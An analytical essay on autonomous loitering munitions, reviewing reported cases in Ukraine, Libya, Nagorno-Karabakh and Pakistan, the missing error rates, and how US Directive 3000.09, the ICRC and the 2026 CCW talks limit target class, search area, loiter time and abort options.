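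dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that ten quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". In this mode, the software searched for targets within a given radius. The crew had no video and no way to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's description of the target class: "Everything it sees will be killed."

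In this test, the search area was almost the only protection against attacking the wrong people. If the software attacks everything it detects, it treats nothing as a false target, and the only safeguards are where the drones search and for how long. Near a front line there may be few civilians, but there are wounded soldiers, people trying to surrender and, a few kilometres away, the crew's own troops. A navigation error of 3 km, which would matter little in open desert, could send such a drone back among Ukrainian troops.

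Based on a later inspection by piloted drones, the Ukrainians concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck. If each of the ten drones tested could hit only one target, most are unaccounted for. Several may have hit the same target, and others may have crashed or found nothing. It is also hard to tell from the air what killed a particular soldier on a battlefield full of other weapons. Such an inspection would probably miss a wounded bystander who had already left.

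Kokhanovskyy's admission is somewhat more believable because he had a reason to keep quiet: Ukraine bans drones from choosing human targets on their own in the final stage of an attack. But he also sells drones, and Ukrainian officials said at the same event that the government was discussing a looser rule with defence companies. His summary of the weapon's effect, "Everything will be dead", is closer to a sales claim than a test result.

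One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. Ukraine did not repeat the test, which suggests that the results were disappointing, but cost, the ban or rapid improvements in other drones could also explain it.

### More than 10,000 Hornets

On 2 September 2026, a defence source told Janes, a defence information company, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months. That is roughly 110 a day. The source also said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, has a range of more than 200 km. Janes describes its camera system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

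This doesn't establish that software chose the targets in most of these strikes, because "AI guidance and targeting" could also describe a weapon that follows a target its operator has picked, as Lancet's software does. The Hornet may have an operator too. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian military blogger who says a pilot can control the Hornet by a signal hidden among civilian wifi traffic. Russians have photographed antennas in its wings. If the link works, some crews may be able to abort an attack, provided they have a usable picture when the software picks a target.

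A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones now fly to their targets on preset routes, while people actively control some of those sent against high-value targets. Nobody steers a drone along a preset route, but a person may still have chosen its target before launch.

The source gave no count of mistakes. If software guided at least 5,000 of the strikes, picking the wrong target 1% of the time would mean at least 50 mistaken attacks, and 10% of the time at least 500. The published figure is compatible with either rate, or with one below 1%.

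Besides the higher success rates for drones with homing software, CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat. Both are gains for the attacker, but like other figures from the war, they don't count mistakes. A drone that failed may have crashed in a field, lost its target or hit a house, and these outcomes are very different for accident risk.

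### Harop and Kargu-2

Harop has a longer combat record than any of these weapons, but an operator normally chooses its targets. In April 2016, Armenia said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers in Nagorno-Karabakh, killing seven people. If that account is right, the operator may have hit the intended vehicle. But a camera shows a bus far more clearly than it shows who is inside, so an operator seeing the same picture could have attacked ordinary passengers. Azerbaijan used Harops again in its 2020 war with Armenia, notably against air defences.

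In May 2025, India said it had attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan. Pakistan identified the weapons as Harops, said it had shot down 25 of them, and reported a civilian death. The two governments disagreed about much of the fighting, so neither account is a reliable guide to the weapons' accuracy. Shooting down an armed weapon over a populated area also creates a danger that target limits, search area, flight time and abort options cannot fully control, because the defenders then influence where the warhead lands.

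The evidence from the Kargu-2 is even weaker. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that Kargu-2s had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the previous year and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself, or that anyone had died as a result. The manufacturer says that an operator carries out the strike. No settings have been published and no software has been recovered, so the case provides little evidence of where the Kargu-2 belongs on Perrow's chart.

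### No error rates

The table compares the cases in which software reportedly chose the target.

| Case | Target class | Search area | Flight time | Abort | Main evidence that software chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Propane tanks | One petrol station | Unpublished | None | Ukrainian experts' reading of recovered software |
| V2U, May 2025 | Probably vehicles and people | Unpublished | Unpublished | Possible through a modem | One Ukrainian expert's account |
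| V2U, late 2025 | Probably vehicles, infrastructure and people | Unpublished | Unpublished | None | Recovered drones with no modem but a computer able to recognise objects |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Anything detected | A set radius, 3 to 5 km away | About 10 minutes to reach it; search time unpublished | None | A manufacturer's statement |
| Hornet, 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished; range over 200 km | Unpublished | Possibly by a hidden radio link | One unnamed defence source |
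| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Disputed | A UN panel's report |

These cases give good reason to believe that some weapons now attack with no abort option. But they can't show whether a larger search area or a longer flight leads to more mistakes, because there are no error rates to compare and hardly any figures for search area or flight time.

Ukraine has used enough Hornets to measure an error rate, if investigators could inspect the results. At a true error rate of 1%, the chance of no mistakes in 300 strikes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 randomly chosen strikes without a mistake would be fairly good evidence that the rate was below 1%. Investigators would have to find out what each weapon hit and what its crew had meant it to hit. This would be difficult because many of the impact sites are in enemy territory.

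Most of the available evidence comes from people with a stake in the war. Ukrainians recover and examine Russian drones, and have good reason to publicise attacks on civilians. Russians are better placed to find mistakes by Ukrainian drones, but have an equally strong motive to exaggerate them. According to Meduza, Ukraine has been testing software that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, and no deaths from those attacks have been reported. The lack of reported deaths is a little reassuring, but Ukraine cannot easily inspect the places it attacked.

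The wrecks that investigators study are also a biased sample, because a weapon that explodes on its target may destroy the computer holding evidence of why it attacked. The software can survive in a weapon that fails to explode, so investigators may learn more about weapons that malfunctioned than about those that killed people.

Civilian deaths are a poor measure of these weapons' error rate. In Zaporizhzhia, the people who launched the drones apparently intended to hit a petrol station, so better recognition software might have made the attack deadlier. The V2U attack on Velykyi Burluk could have been a software mistake or an attack on the kind of vehicle the Russians had chosen to target. Counting both as accidents could make the technology look less reliable than it is, and would treat a decision to attack civilians as an engineering fault.

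## Rules that limit the settings

Most rules on autonomous weapons limit the same four settings, but they seldom give numbers. They usually leave commanders or governments to set the maximum search area and flight time.

### Directive 3000.09

The American policy limits search time and area directly. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires a weapon to complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A Harpy without a data link can't get that input, so it could comply only by ending the engagement on its own.

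A weapon that leaves the intended area or searches for longer than intended breaks this rule, but the rule sets no maximum area or search time. If a commander intends a nine-hour search of 50 square kilometres, a weapon that does exactly that complies, however many lorries enter the area. The directive also leaves "engagement" undefined. The time limit covers the whole search if an engagement begins at activation, which is when SIPRI thinks an attack begins, but it might cover only the dive if an engagement begins when the seeker selects an object.

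The target class partly determines whether a weapon counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon sent to attack any T-72 it finds is autonomous.

Search area and flight time also affect a weapon's category. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures meant to ensure that the seeker detects only the chosen target when it switches on. A crew firing HARM at a known radar can do this, but a crew sending Harpy to circle for hours can't, even if the two seekers are equally good.

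Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the design and the planned use account for risks to non-targets. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects are exempt, but no lethal autonomous weapon that targets people is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no autonomous mode, so a munition designed to start choosing targets when its communications link fails would need approval.

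The directive is less clear about aborts. It requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions and adopts an ethical principle that the military should be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A strict reading would rule out a weapon that nobody can reach for nine hours. But the directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes those without a supervising operator, which suggests that the ability of a weapon to stop itself might be enough.

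The directive sets no maximum error rate either. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and states that this doesn't mean the lowest possible level.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires a yearly review, the first fixed revision cycle since the directive appeared in 2012. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, still treated the update as unfinished, and it is unclear whether a new version followed.

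The memorandum aims in part to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, credited the existing directive with keeping weapons within a geographic area and letting people terminate their use. He worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit human judgement. Faster approval would give testers less time to discover what else triggers an attack, though it wouldn't loosen any setting by itself.

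CSIS argues that the policy should go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense for a weapon like Lancet, which usually relies on another drone to find its target. Strict limits on the munition would achieve little if unsupervised software outside the munition had already chosen the target.

Congress could put limits into law, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. Three days after the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress on legislation in committee.

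It also describes a dispute over a supplier's limits. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions. A supplier's limits are therefore vulnerable if its main customer objects to them.

### The Red Cross position

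Since 2021, the ICRC has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. It also wants militaries to use them only in certain situations, for example where there are no civilians, and with enough human supervision for someone to intervene or deactivate the weapon in time.

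These limits cover all four settings. Harpy fits the limit on target class well because air-defence radars are military by nature, but a Harpy without a link to an operator does not meet the requirement for supervision. Harop's listed targets include supply depots. An autonomous weapon that could attack depots would be harder to justify because a depot may look like a civilian warehouse.

Rules can also limit scale, which for loitering munitions mainly means how many a commander launches. Limiting that number addresses the danger of a flaw shared across munitions, which limits on each one's search area and flight time would do little to reduce.

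The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from 18 November, urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Governments were then meeting in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate limits to preserve that control.

### What the UN experts had agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. An expert group under the convention has discussed autonomous weapons for years. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

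| Setting | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | ICRC | UN expert group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | New review if targets change substantially | No people; for example, only objects that are military by nature | Limit types of target |
| Search area | As the commander and operator intend | Limit area; for example, only where there are no civilians | Limit geographical scope |
| Loiter duration | As the commander and operator intend | Limit duration | Limit duration |
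| Abort option | End the engagement or ask an operator if it exceeds these limits | Supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Not on the list |

The experts' wording is close to the Red Cross's on three settings, but much weaker in effect, because "should" and "when necessary" let each government decide whether its own weapons need limiting. The list also includes training for operators, but even trained operators can't stop a weapon they have no link to.

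The group adopted another report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down and blames the Russian and US governments.

### The November 2026 conference

Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. If all 98 supporters were parties, they made up just over three-quarters of the membership. The UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV also urged stricter rules, as Euronews reported in *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026). Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons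 Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that all the others support. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
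- On Friday, the proposal became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

States gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The deleted phrase mattered because a cap on search area or flight time is a restriction. The experts can still propose such a cap, but their mandate no longer mentions restrictions, and any government that opposes the idea can refuse to agree.

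Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly favours a treaty. The final talks took place behind closed doors, and he describes Russia's objections to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" as reported. He offers less evidence against the United States. He says it helped weaken the text in September and again during the week, but the final objections he describes were Russia's. Ziegler's account at least confirms that states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

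Løvold thinks governments serious about limits will now have to pursue them outside the convention. A smaller group could agree on firmer rules much faster, but those rules wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. A treaty like this might still influence what manufacturers in its member states design and sell.

### Ukraine's wartime limit

Ukraine reportedly bans drones from choosing human targets in the final stage of an attack, when an abort is least likely to work. As reported, the rule restricts only the target class, not the search area or flight time, and it seems to allow software that follows a target an operator has already picked.

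Ukraine has kept this rule even though jamming gives it a strong reason to let software take over, so such a limit is at least politically possible in wartime. But officials have discussed relaxing it, and the reported 2024 test near Chasiv Yar seems to conflict with it, unless the rule came later or the test was an exception.

### Can anyone trust a limit held in software?

Limits on settings reduce a weapon's risk while preserving much of its military value. In the earlier example with no real target present, shrinking the search area from 50 square kilometres to 5 cut the chance of a false target attack from 39% to 5%. A crew with good information about a radar's position would lose little by searching only the smaller area. A ban would prevent all false target attacks, but it would also rule out using the weapon against a radar in an empty desert.

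Critics answer that a software limit lasts only until somebody changes it. A crew can enlarge a boundary or add to a target list between flights without changing the hardware. Just Security points out that some weapons could already attack without an operator, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The directive requires a new senior review only when a change puts a weapon substantially outside what officials approved. If officials approved a long list of radars, a commander can switch from targeting one type to targeting the whole list without a new review.

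Outsiders also can't see these limits, because a munition set to search 5 square kilometres looks exactly like one set to search 50. They learn little from national reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process.

Jamming can remove the option to abort or shift the search area, and it can also weaken political support for a limit. If a rule required weapons to stop whenever they lost contact, and jammers kept defeating them, a government would have good reason to abandon the rule.

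The four settings are not equally vulnerable to these problems.

| Setting | What usually enforces it | Effect of jamming | Limit that is hard to loosen between flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | A stored list or trained software | Little direct effect, though decoys may fool the seeker | A seeker that can detect only one kind of signal |
| Search area | Stored coordinates | May shift the area | Small fuel supply, which limits distance but not direction |
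| Loiter duration | A timer and the fuel supply | Little | Small fuel supply or a sealed timer |
| Abort option | A radio link and an operator | May remove it | A built-in rule to stop on losing contact |

A limit on loiter duration is the easiest to enforce because a weapon can't fly without fuel, whatever its software allows. The abort option is the hardest to enforce because a government can require a radio but can't guarantee that the signal will get through.

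### Hardware limits, logs and new tests

The headline of the Washington Examiner article calls for "hardcoding" human control, meaning building it in so that users can't simply switch it off. The simplest example of a built-in limit is a small battery, which strictly limits how much ground a weapon can search but puts almost no limit on where. For example, a weapon that flies at 120 km/h, scans a strip 500 metres wide and has power for 40 minutes can search at most 40 square kilometres, and less if it first has to travel. But it could search anywhere within 80 km of its launch point, a circle of about 20,000 square kilometres.

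Inspectors could check a battery or a radio far more easily than a target list. For example, investigators noticed that later V2Us had no modem. But finding a radio would show only that an abort was possible, not that anyone was watching the video.

Fixed limits also conflict with the directive's requirement for tests showing that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The ability to correct a faulty target list also makes it possible to widen a sound one. Designers could keep the recognition software changeable and put the maximum flight time in a separate component that crews cannot alter. The directive's anti-tamper requirement would help against hackers and thieves, but it would not stop a commander with the authority to change a setting from doing so.

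Logs could record who changed each setting. A single-use weapon often destroys its own records, so the crew's control station would have to save the target list, boundary, time limit and software version before launch. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Investigators who recovered an unexploded munition could then check whether its software matched the record.

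Logs would work better within a military than between enemies. The directive asks for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, which doesn't include foreign inspectors. A government could hand over false records, or refuse to hand over any on the grounds that its target lists are secret. Logs would still help a military discover that one of its units had been widening search areas, and might deter units from doing so.

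The 2023 directive already requires new testing after each change. Testers must check that changes to a weapon in service have not weakened its critical safety features. They must also watch for new "operating states", such as circling, diving or waiting for an operator. If a change alters how the weapon switches between states, for example by letting it dive after losing contact, the whole system may need testing again.

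If engineers updated the software every two weeks and each time repeated the 300 or so trial attacks needed to show an error rate below 1%, they would need 7,800 trials a year. The directive encourages simulation, which makes that many trials practical, but simulation can only reveal errors caused by objects that somebody thought to include, such as a lorry that the seeker mistakes for a target. Testers could save live trials for changes that affect target recognition or the abort function, and rely on simulation for the rest.

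War increases the pressure to skip review and testing. Under the 2023 directive, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate testing requirements. If a new directive lets the Pentagon waive or shorten testing too, a commander could receive a weapon with the same stated limits but much weaker evidence that it stays within them.
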